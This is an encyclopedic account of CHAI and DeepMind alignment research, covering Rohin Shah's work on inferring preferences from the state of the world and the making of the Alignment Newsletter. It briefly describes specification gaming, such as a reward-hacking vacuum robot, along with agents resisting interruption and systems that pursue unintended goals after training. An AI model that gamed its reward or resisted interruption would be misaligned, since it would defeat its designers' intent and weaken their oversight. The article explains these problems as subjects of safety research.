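# Berkeley alignment researchers at DeepMind and the Alignment Newsletter

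## CHAI, DeepMind's safety researchers and the field in 2018

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In the late 2010s, people worked on it at places including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. From 2020 on, several researchers who had trained or held posts at CHAI joined DeepMind's safety teams. Rohin Shah joined in 2020, after a doctorate at Berkeley. DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, where Shah now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the laboratory's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Shah also founded the Alignment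 Newsletter, a public digest of alignment research that ran from 2018 to 2022.

CHAI and DeepMind had a good deal in common before anyone changed jobs, so it is harder to tell which ideas the researchers brought with them than to list who moved. This section therefore starts with what each institution was doing around 2018.

### A field of one or two hundred people

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still called the field "emerging", and it was certainly small. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah guessed that if most technical safety researchers and most people in AI strategy and policy had subscribed to his newsletter, they would make up only 100 to 200 of its 889 subscribers. The figure is rough because he made no count, but he was as well placed to guess as anyone. In a field that small, a handful of people changing employers was a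 large shift.

Alignment researchers worked at a few organisations with quite different ideas of the problem. Shah described these organisations in a 2019 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, warning that he did not know all of them well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, wanted a theory of intelligence first, because it believed that people will need something close to proof before they trust a system far more intelligent than themselves, and that extrapolating from experiments cannot provide it. CHAI, DeepMind and much of OpenAI's safety team worked more directly on getting AI systems to do what people want, starting with the systems of the day. Shah conceded that most of their techniques would probably not scale up to superintelligent AI, but the hope was that enough small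 advances would add up. Other researchers at OpenAI, and the San Francisco non-profit Ought, looked for schemes that could in principle align a very powerful system, for instance by having AI systems help people judge work too complex for a person to judge alone. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had, in Shah's view, no single direction. A few researchers worked alone in cities such as Toronto and Montreal.

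### CHAI and the case against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, launched CHAI in August 2016. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, supported the launch with $5,555,550 over five years. Much of its reasoning was that a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and would help establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. Russell's co-investigators and collaborators included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, and others at Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

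Engineers usually build AI by writing down an objective, assuming that it is complete and correct, and building a machine to optimise it. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, calls this the "standard model". He argues that people leave things out when they state objectives, and a machine that optimises the stated objective has no incentive to protect what they forgot. In an example from his textbook, a vacuum robot earns a reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. On a larger scale, he blames social media algorithms that maximise users' "engagement" for a drift towards extremes. A designer can correct a vacuum robot after the fact, but a more capable machine may find such loopholes faster and leave people less able to intervene. Russell therefore wants to change the standard model itself rather than the individual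 objectives.

In Russell's alternative, the machine's objective is to help people realise the future they prefer. It is explicitly uncertain what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence. Russell expects such machines to act cautiously and defer to people, even letting a person switch them off, a case CHAI researchers analysed in an early paper. He also claims that under some conditions they can be proved beneficial. Much depends on those conditions, above all on how well a machine can infer preferences from behaviour.

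CHAI's programme thus depended on reward learning, which means inferring what a person wants from behaviour, feedback or other evidence instead of writing the objective by hand. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Normally the designer supplies the reward function, the rule that assigns the numbers, and the system finds the behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to establish around 2000, the system observes behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Usually many reward functions fit. The method also assumes that the person acts optimally or nearly so, which people do not. If the machine cannot tell which of a person's choices are mistakes, very different sets of values can explain the same behaviour.

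A person's behaviour is only one source of evidence about what they want. They can also pick the better of two samples of a system's behaviour, or write a rough reward function that the machine treats as further evidence. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah described all of this as a matter of user interfaces. Writing a reward function is easier than programming every step, but the designer still has to foresee the right behaviour in every situation. The goal of reward learning is to find an interface that is easier to use.

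### The assistance game

CHAI's best-known formal idea is the assistance game, which models reward learning as a game in which a machine helps a person achieve goals that the person knows and the machine must infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) introduced the model two months before CHAI opened, and the paper's title was the model's original name.

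"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses two problems with having a robot observe people and copy their goals. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might come to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second problem is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as though no robot were there, but making coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot is a poor way to teach it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil asks what the buttons do.

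Formally, the game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and consists of the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where

- S is the set of states the world can be in;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and θ, one member of it, stands for what the human wants;
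- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, the same number for both players;
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come;
- γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Play starts with a draw of a state and a θ from P₀. The human sees θ. The robot does not, though it knows the probabilities. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The human's policy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the robot's can depend only on what has happened. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

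Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ).

No term in that sum rewards teaching or learning. Both emerge because the robot can earn the shared reward more reliably when it knows more about θ, so the human gains by teaching it.

In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. Suppose also that the robot assumes it is watching an expert at work and starts with every θ equally likely. If it sees two paperclips, it infers that θ is above one half, probably well above, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person.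 If the person makes one of each, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 at the start and gains 3.2 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstration is not, in general, part of the best joint policy.

They also show that the game is easier to solve than it looks. Cooperative games are extremely hard to solve when each player has private information, but here the only private information is θ. One can therefore rewrite the game as a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The robot then only needs to track the current state and its belief about θ. Such problems are still hard, and the solution assumes that the human and robot have coordinated perfectly in advance, which real users and their machines have not done. Six years later, Russell still placed the work in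 its "first phase" as a practical framework.

### DeepMind's safety group before 2020

DeepMind's safety group had at least four early members, none of whom came from CHAI. In late 2016 Business Insider reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined the group, but it could not establish when the group had formed and named no founder. The most likely founder is Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who published with the group. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. Leike was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. Tom Everitt, the fourth early member, was at both DeepMind and the Australian National University in 2017.

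Four subjects account for much of what they did:

- Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies the wording of its objective and defeats the purpose, as the vacuum robot does.
- Side effects are damage done on the way to a goal, which 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on such subjects, illustrated with a machine that breaks a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path.
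- Reward modelling trains one model on a user's feedback and then uses that model's output as the reward for another system.
- Agent incentives concern what a system stands to gain from a given kind of behaviour, such as resisting interruption; Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* dates the laboratory's work on "safely interruptible" agents to June 2016.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) brings several of these subjects together in a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning systems. Each environment gives the system a visible reward and also scores it on a hidden performance function. If the two measures differ, the problem is one of specification, because the reward fails to capture what the designers want. If they agree and the system still does badly, for instance because conditions have changed since training, the problem is one of robustness.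 CHAI's programme dealt almost entirely with specification problems.

Reward modelling was the DeepMind work closest to Berkeley's. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) laid out the plan, which assumed that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, much as an image classifier learns to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. This is a version of Russell's objection to hand-written objectives. It was DeepMind's agenda about two years before Shah arrived, so he and later arrivals cannot have brought reward learning in general with them.

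It is difficult to tell how much the plan owed to Berkeley. The acknowledgements in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* list people at DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, but not CHAI. Acknowledgements are weak evidence, though, and the paper cites Abbeel's early work on inverse reinforcement learning. The two approaches also modelled the human differently. In DeepMind's, the user gives feedback and the reward model is fitted to it, whereas in an assistance game the human is a player with a reason to teach the AI.

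Shah also said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he and others at CHAI had concentrated on conceptual advances, using simple algorithms in toy environments, while the DeepMind and OpenAI safety teams tried to make reward learning work in harder settings such as Atari games and simulated robots. That seems right as a general tendency, but DeepMind's gridworlds were also toy environments, and some CHAI researchers had begun to use complex ones.

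### How the work circulated

CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective general AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and IJCAI. Russell wanted the new model to become normal practice across AI and feared it would otherwise stay within a "relatively small and cloistered" safety community. Researchers also posted papers on arXiv, a server where anyone can read them before or without formal publication.

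Much of the discussion never became papers. It took place on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research that opened in 2018. Long series of posts there served as textbooks, including one from MIRI on agents that are part of their own environment and one by Shah on value learning. DeepMind's researchers used the forums too. When the laboratory started a safety blog in September 2018, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2018), announced it on both sites in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* and summarized its first post, which sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance.

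This was hard for an outsider to follow. Someone who wanted to compare the assistance game with reward modelling had to know about, and find, a conference paper, a preprint and a series of forum posts. Google Scholar would turn up the academic ideas but was little help with those posted on forums. Shah could describe only one of MIRI's two main lines of research, because MIRI had published nothing about the other. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he admitted that he mostly wrote for technical safety researchers and relied on jargon and intuitions that he did not explain, and he was surprised that so many other people subscribed. Even he had trouble finding the literature. He used blogs, other newsletters, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for filtering new preprints, but by April 2019 he found Twitter less useful and Arxiv Sanity close to useless.

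### Main dates

- **August 2016:** Russell launches CHAI at Berkeley.
- **April 2018:** Shah sends the first Alignment Newsletter to himself and one test recipient on 9 April, then announces it publicly; the second issue has 141 subscribers.
- **2020:** Shah moves from CHAI to DeepMind.
- **2022:** The last issues of the newsletter appear.
- **By early 2024:** Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original co-investigators, becomes head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.
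- **July 2026:** The AGI Safety and Alignment Team publishes its latest report on its work.

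## Rohin Shah's path from Berkeley to DeepMind

Rohin Shah began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2014, two years before CHAI opened. He first worked on program synthesis, in which a computer writes programs from a description of what they should do. According to his biography on CHAI's website, he moved to the centre after three years, having come to believe that making AI safe and aligned mattered a great deal. His fourth year began in 2017, so he had been at CHAI for less than a year when he sent out the first Alignment Newsletter in April 2018.

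His supervisors at CHAI were Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who wrote the assistance game paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another doctoral student they supervised. Shah's training was therefore probably closer to the centre's main ideas than most students' was.

### Doubts about inverse reinforcement learning

Shah's early research at CHAI dealt with a known weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, its assumption that people pursue their goals well. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he gave the example of a graduate student who procrastinates and misses a paper deadline. A machine that assumes the student plans well might conclude that graduate students like missing deadlines. Shah tried to avoid this error by having a neural network learn people's systematic mistakes together with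 their goals.

An impossibility result shows that such a method cannot rule out any goal from behaviour alone. Someone who picks an apple over an orange may prefer oranges but have a bias that makes him always choose the opposite of what he wants. The machine therefore needs some assumption about people, and Shah assumed that they are often close to rational and plan in similar ways on similar tasks. In simplified settings with biased people, this did somewhat better than assuming that they act optimally. He did not think the results were great and placed himself "more on the negative side".

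More broadly, Shah would not want a machine to pursue people's current values into the far future, even if it had worked them out exactly, because people have never had to think about most of what the future may contain. For instance, if software copies of people became possible, one person could copy himself millions of times and win every vote, and a present-day commitment to equality might seem to allow it. Shah preferred AI systems that do what people want now and adapt as people change.

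In his dissertation, he therefore studied the more modest question of how a machine can fill the gaps in an instruction, and left aside what people ultimately value.

### The evidence in an unbroken vase

Shah's 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, starts from the fact that people have usually been living or working in a place before a robot arrives. They have already arranged it to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they want. The evidence is best for preferences that people forget to mention. For example, nobody tells a robot waiter to keep dirt off the furniture, because the furniture is already clean and everyone is used to it.

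The idea first appeared in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, a 2019 conference paper by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, including Abbeel and Dragan. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019), Shah also explained it on the Berkeley AI Research blog and the Alignment Forum, addressing machine learning researchers and the safety community separately.

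In the paper's main example, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the direct path. The robot can predict that it will break the vase, but it can't know that this matters because its reward covers only the door. However, the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time. She would have broken it if she had wanted it broken, and she would probably have knocked it over by now if she didn't care about it.

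Shah and his co-authors turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which works as follows:

1. **Candidate rewards.** The designer lists features of a state, f(s), such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on a carpet. A candidate reward gives each feature a weight, so that r(s; θ) = θ · f(s). The robot has to find the weights θ.
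2. **Simulated behaviour.** The robot assumes that Alice acted for T steps before it arrived, and that her chance of taking action a in state s was proportional to exp(Q(s, a; θ)), where Q measures how well she can expect to do after that action. She acts almost at random when her options are about equally good, and chooses reliably when much depends on the choice.
3. **Likelihood of the observed state.** The probability of finding the world in state s₀ is the sum of the probabilities of every past that ends there: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ).
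4. **Update.** For each of those pasts, the robot works out which change in θ would make that past more likely. It averages these changes, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable given s₀ and the current θ, moves θ in the resulting direction, and repeats.

A technique called dynamic programming, which reuses calculations that many pasts share, saves the robot from going through the pasts one at a time.

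The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose Alice crosses the room, the direct route breaks the vase, and walking round it takes one unit of effort. Let c be how bad a broken vase is for her, in the same units. By the rule in step 2, she walks round with probability 1 / (1 + e^(1 − c)). The robot starts out considering three values of c equally likely, then sees an intact vase. In the last column, Alice has crossed three times, choosing her route independently each time.

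| Candidate | c | Chance of an intact vase after one crossing | Robot's belief after one crossing | Robot's belief after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wants the vase intact | 3 | 0.88 | 74% | 97% |
| Alice does not care | 0 | 0.27 | 22% | 3% |
| Alice wants it broken | −2 | 0.05 | 4% | under 0.1% |

RLSP adjusts c continuously, whereas the table compares three fixed values. After one crossing, the slope of the log-likelihood is the probability that Alice would have broken the vase if the robot's current guess for c were right. At c = 0 that probability is 0.73, so the robot raises c. The slope shrinks as c grows but never reaches zero, so c would rise for ever without a prior. Shah and his co-authors used a Gaussian prior, which favours small weights. With a standard normal prior, c settles at about 0.6 after one crossing and 1.3 after three.

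The inference also depends on where the vase stands. If Alice would have to go five units out of her way to break it, it survives 99.3% of crossings when she does not care about it and more than 99.9% when she does, so the robot learns almost nothing from finding it whole.

### Tests in small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, simple maps with few states and possible actions. In each one, the robot's stated reward left something out. The robot added the reward it had inferred from the initial state and acted on the sum.

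They compared it with three other robots. One followed the stated reward alone, and another also had a penalty for any change in the features. The third used relative reachability, a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had published that method in 2018, and the toy train test below follows a suggestion in the same paper. So before Shah applied his own ideas at DeepMind, he was already working on one of its problems and comparing his work with one of its methods.

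| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train to avoid | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples with no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train in batteries, as the stated reward asks | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
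| Keep a train in batteries, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the toy train to stop its location from changing. Both penalties also counted putting a battery in the train as a side effect. Shah objects to such methods because people want many side effects. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot that goes out to buy coffee because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine.

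RLSP's score in the table probably overstates its ability, though, because its inventors designed the tests to show its properties. One of the successes also rested on a partly wrong inference. The robot saw that a battery was gone and the train was running, and concluded both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. It could hardly distinguish these explanations from a single state. It did the right thing in that world, but might not in a world where batteries had other uses.

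Given the arithmetic above, one would expect the robot to fail with the far-away vase. Curiously, it avoided breaking the vase when it did not know where Alice had started and treated every starting point as equally likely, because it then also considered journeys on which she would have met the vase.

The robot's assumption about how long Alice had been acting mattered more. When it assumed too short a time, it learned little about her goals. Assuming too long a time still let it learn what to leave alone, but made it worse at finding tasks to do. For example, if it assumed Alice had been acting for a hundred steps, two apples in a basket would suggest that she does not care much for apples.

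RLSP relies on two models that a real robot would not have. The first is a model of the environment, which it needs to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. The second is a model of how Alice chooses, so the impossibility result applies here too. RLSP assumes that her actions are usually close to the best ones, and a systematic bias in her choices would make its inferences wrong. The designer must also supply the right features. Even then, the method misses anything people like but did not bring about. Shah and his co-authors give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

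The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving things as they are, a problem Shah calls a "status quo bias". A robot that sees an untidy room may infer that its owner does not mind the mess, when she has just been too busy to clean. The experiments add the inferred reward to the stated one, which is a rough fix.

In his dissertation, Shah modeled the whole problem using the basic structure of the assistance game. The robot forms its first beliefs about the reward from the state of the room, then revises them as it interacts with the person. This is better than adding two numbers because the robot has a reason to keep learning when the state of the room conflicts with the instruction.

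### From gridworlds to a simulated cheetah

A robot with continuously moving joints has too many possible pasts to sum over. While at CHAI, David Lindner of ETH Zurich, who later worked at DeepMind, addressed this problem by developing Deep RLSP with Shah, Abbeel and Dragan. Deep RLSP samples plausible pasts instead.

The practical attraction was training with less human input. Using human feedback to teach a simulated cheetah to run takes 750 comparisons between video clips, according to AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021). Lindner, Shah and colleagues wanted to teach such skills from a handful of states, or only one, in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021).

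Deep RLSP simulates backwards. One neural network looks at the present state and guesses the action that led to it, and another guesses the state before that action. Repeating this gives a possible past. The system then goes to the start of that past and simulates forwards, acting on its current guess about the reward. The update to the weights is roughly

(average features on the backward path) − (average features on the forward path).

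Suppose the vase is intact but the current guess is that Alice wants it broken. The backward path has to end with an intact vase, but Alice smashes it on the forward path. This difference lowers the reward for a broken vase, and the learning stops when the two paths agree.

Features are harder to get in this setting because no one can write a useful list by hand. The system can't learn them from the reward update either, because with only one state to learn from, it might settle on a reward that merely recognises that state. Lindner and his co-authors instead had a separate network learn a compressed description of states in advance, mostly from random movement. They also started with pasts one step long and gradually lengthened them, which turned out to be crucial.

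Deep RLSP had mixed results. For each task, the researchers trained a system on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour, and gave only those to Deep RLSP. When the task was to make a cheetah run forwards, the original system scored 13,236, while Deep RLSP scored 4,591 from one state and 6,917 from ten. A much simpler method, which rewards the cheetah for resembling the observed state and doesn't simulate the past, scored 6,466 from one state. On running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. A single snapshot of a running cheetah includes the speed of its joints, which is apparently nearly enough to specify running.

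The better evidence for simulating the past comes from balancing. On an inverted pendulum, Deep RLSP scored about 300 out of 1,000 and the simple method scored 6, although an existing imitation method that also saw the actions scored 1,000. Deep RLSP also learned from one state to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though rather unsteadily. The simple method produced nothing that looked like balancing. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match a jumping skill closely. The researchers judged these last two skills by watching videos, because there was no true reward to measure and their attempt at a numerical comparison was inconclusive.

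Lindner and colleagues found the backward-looking networks hard to train, and the method needs a simulator and a lot of computing. It also assumes that one person shaped the environment, though most rooms reflect compromises among several people. The preferences it recovered in the experiments were those of trained programs, not people. The experiments show that the method can sometimes work with complicated bodies, but not how well it would work with human beings, whose mistakes had originally troubled Shah.

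### Three graduates and their destinations

CHAI announced in July 2020 that three of its doctoral students had accepted jobs. Shah was to join DeepMind as a research scientist. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who combined machine learning with safety analysis from control theory, became an assistant professor of electrical engineering at Princeton that summer. Hadfield-Menell was to start as an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021.

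CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*, a notice from January 2021, describes Shah as already working on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, so the 2022 date on some aggregator pages is too late. He must have started between the two announcements, most likely in late 2020. His April 2021 paper with Lindner still gave Berkeley as his affiliation, and it belongs with his Berkeley work.

Of the three, only Shah went to an AI company. Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on the assistance game paper, was the obvious person to bring that model to a new institution, and he took it to a university. Shah knew the model well and had used it in his dissertation, but he had built his own research around a narrower question.

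He soon moved away from that question too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), he said he had spent much of the past year thinking about inner alignment, the problem of a system that behaves well in training but competently does something its designers did not intend in new circumstances. Inferring rewards better does not solve this problem, because it can arise even when the training reward is correct.

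### Why he works at a company

Shah explained his goals at DeepMind in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). By then he led the Alignment team, one of two safety teams at the laboratory. He advised on many projects and spent much of his remaining time persuading the rest of DeepMind to treat alignment as part of its core work.

Shah expected most of his impact to come from advising a laboratory that builds AGI, "probably DeepMind", on how to align its systems. He doubted that anyone would find a technique with something like a proof behind it. If someone did, and it was cheap, he thought he could get everyone to use it. Instead, he expected experts to disagree about which methods work and even about which problems matter. A laboratory might then choose a poor method over a better and cheaper one because it had not asked the right people.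 On this view, publishing good research from a university might not be enough, and somebody who understands the research has to be there when the company decides.

Another advantage of working at a company is access to large models. Shah discussed the value of such models when he was asked for the best argument against the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. He said that some safety research goes better with the most capable models. For example, if researchers use AI systems to criticise each other's answers, more capable systems give better criticism. Shah's own Berkeley papers had not needed large models, and their largest experiments used a simulated cheetah.

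Shah described a range of views within DeepMind. Some colleagues had worried about existential risk for years and now felt more urgency. Others had come to do interesting machine learning, had rarely thought about AGI, and were becoming more open to arguments about risk. He acknowledged that he saw more of the anxiety than the excitement, because anxious people came to the safety team's chat channels to ask what the team was going to do. He also thought DeepMind had a commercial reason to listen, since its models were already capable enough for many products and getting them to behave as intended had become the bottleneck. He favoured slowing AI progress worldwide if someone could enforce it, and said that many colleagues agreed, including some outside the safety teams. He was less sure that any one company should slow down alone.

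The weak point in this case for working inside a company is that an adviser has influence only while managers choose to listen, and outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. Shah discussed a related issue in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a later interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025, when Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment. He opposed firm public commitments by AI companies, arguing that the best course changes with the research and that companies can get out of their promises anyway. He also said he found Google's statements easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because Google is "paranoid" about anything it says it will do.

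He was speaking for himself, not for Google, but he was still judging his employer against its competitors. His preferred check on the companies, which does not depend on trusting him, was outside evaluators with enough access to learn how a laboratory really works. They would publish their findings and would not share the biases of its employees.

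## How the Alignment Newsletter was made, 2018 to 2022

The Alignment Newsletter grew out of a suggestion at a CHAI seminar that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to each other. Shah was already collecting papers and summarising them in his own notes, so he volunteered to do the job for everyone. He recalls in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that he thought he could save his colleagues even more time by adding a quick summary of each paper and telling them when it would be worth reading in full.

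### Two months in private

Shah sent five issues within CHAI in just under two months. By the fourth he had more links than he could summarise, so he began sending some without summaries. He also sorted the entries into more categories. His colleagues found the emails useful, and he soon thought of making them public, but he kept them inside CHAI while still changing the format.

He wanted to be fairly confident in the newsletter before launching it, because he thought people had a limited willingness to try new things and a bad newsletter would use some of it up for everyone. If two to five alignment newsletters had already started and fizzled out, he reasoned, people would expect the next one to fail too and would not subscribe.

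For the same reason, he privately committed to writing the newsletter for at least six months, as long as most other people still thought it valuable. He accepted the risk that nobody would want a newsletter about alignment, but he did not want it to fail just because he had lost motivation. By April 2019 he had replaced this with a rolling three-month commitment. If he decided to stop, he would continue for three more months and use the time to work out what should happen to the newsletter.

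Shah sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 and later added public versions of the five internal emails to the archive. A year later, he could not point to any good outcome of the six-month commitment, but he still thought he had been right to make it. His one regret about the preparation was not studying other newsletters, such as Import AI, which covers AI research in general. He thought they might have shown him from the start that readers value opinions and detailed summaries, which took him a couple of months to work out.

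### From paper to email

Shah first had to find papers, and by April 2019 the online tools he used for this were no longer working well. He suspected that Twitter had learned to show him attention-grabbing posts, although he tried not to click on them. If he could not find a better source, he planned to summarise any academic papers that interested him, even if they were not new.

He then read each paper or post he had chosen and wrote a summary and an opinion. At first he wrote summaries only to help researchers decide whether to read the original. Later he wanted some summaries to replace it, and for papers he often tried to write something more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion. He came to call the first kind "advertisements", which give the problem and the results, and the second kind "explanations", which also cover the key insight behind the results, with examples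 and definitions of the jargon. Over three years he moved towards explanations, so the entries got longer and each issue had fewer. Shah included opinions because authors tend to think well of their own ideas, though he kept strong criticism out of the public edition.

In issue 173, late in the newsletter's run, Shah explains a DeepMind paper about whether developers with a fixed amount of computing power should train a larger language model or use more text. The researchers built a model called Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and trained it on four times as much data. The two models took the same amount of computation to train, and Chinchilla did better on a wide variety of measures. After giving this result, Shah tells readers that they can skip to his opinion, because the rest is quantitative detail. The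 explanation is available on the page of the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, the newsletter's audio edition.

The detail runs as follows. Let N be the best number of parameters for a computing budget C, and D the best amount of data. Assume that both grow as powers of C:

N = k₁Cᵃ and D = k₂Cᵇ

The computation needed for training is proportional to N × D, so a + b = 1. To estimate a, the researchers trained models of many sizes. For each value of C, they fitted a parabola to the models' errors and took its lowest point as the best size. This gave a = 0.49, and two other methods gave 0.5 and 0.46. If a and b are both 0.5, someone with ten times the computing power should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times the data. An earlier study's estimate of a = 0.74 implies a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data.

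In his commentary on the paper, Shah asked what it meant for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Developers could now get better results from the same computing power, which suggests an earlier date. However, one forecasting method starts from the number of parameters an advanced system would need, and the paper implied that training a model of any given size takes more computation than people had thought. Changing only the computation estimate in that forecast would make the date later. Shah did not settle which effect was larger.

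Each entry went into the newsletter database, a spreadsheet Shah had set up before the launch to replace a Google document listing his reading. He wrote a script to generate the email from the spreadsheet. He suggested that readers think of him as someone who maintains a giant spreadsheet and "incidentally" sends out a list of changes every week. He used the database a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper.

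Shah wrote his own script, so he could adapt the system as the newsletter changed. The script reported an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if it did not recognise the summariser's name. It also generated two editions from the same spreadsheet, and the one for CHAI included the strong criticism. When another writer joined, Shah added a column for the summariser and changed a few lines of code. He had long copied links to earlier entries by hand, but later added a tag that found and inserted them automatically.

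The last steps were proofreading, correcting typos and updating the database, which took about half an hour per issue in 2019. Subscribers received the newsletter by email, and Shah also posted it on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter. Some mistakes got through. The podcast page for issue 173, for example, calls existing language models "overtrained", when the Chinchilla result was that they were undertrained. Shah sometimes corrected an issue in the next one. Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, told readers that his comment the week before on a graph of computing power over time had been true but misleading.

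### The cost in hours

By April 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours, including two to five hours by two volunteers. Shah's share had stayed at about 15 hours since the launch, because the volunteers took over some summaries as the newsletter became more detailed. He estimated he had spent 700 to 800 hours on it in the first year, which fits 52 issues at 15 hours each.

He would have spent some of that time reading papers anyway. At first he wanted to read and summarise a lot of papers for his own benefit, so the newsletter added only four or five hours a week. A year later he wanted to read less, and it added eight to ten. Over the year this came to 300 to 400 extra hours, comparable to the total time he had spent on two research projects, the one on the unbroken vase and the one on learning people's systematic mistakes. His total for the projects included writing the papers and blog posts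 and giving talks.

### Subscribers

The newsletter had 889 subscribers after a year and 2,443 after three. In December 2021, its wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, listed over 2,600. Editors kept that figure when they updated the entry in March and May 2022.

| Date | Subscribers | Share opening an issue | Approximate opens | Share clicking a link |
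|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2018 | 141 | – | – | – |
| April 2019 | 889 | just over 50% | 450 | 10–15% |
| April 2021 | 2,443 | 39% | 950 | 4% |
| May 2022 | over 2,600 | – | – | – |

In the first year, the newsletter usually gained between 0 and 25 subscribers a week. Seven weeks exceeded that range and accounted for 520 of the 887 people who joined after the first issue. Shah listed those weeks with the likely causes of the growth.

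| Issues | New subscribers | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 139 | Shah's announcement |
| 3 to 4 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| 14 to 15 | 77 | Unknown |
| 16 to 17 | 112 | A tweet by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about his favourite newsletters |
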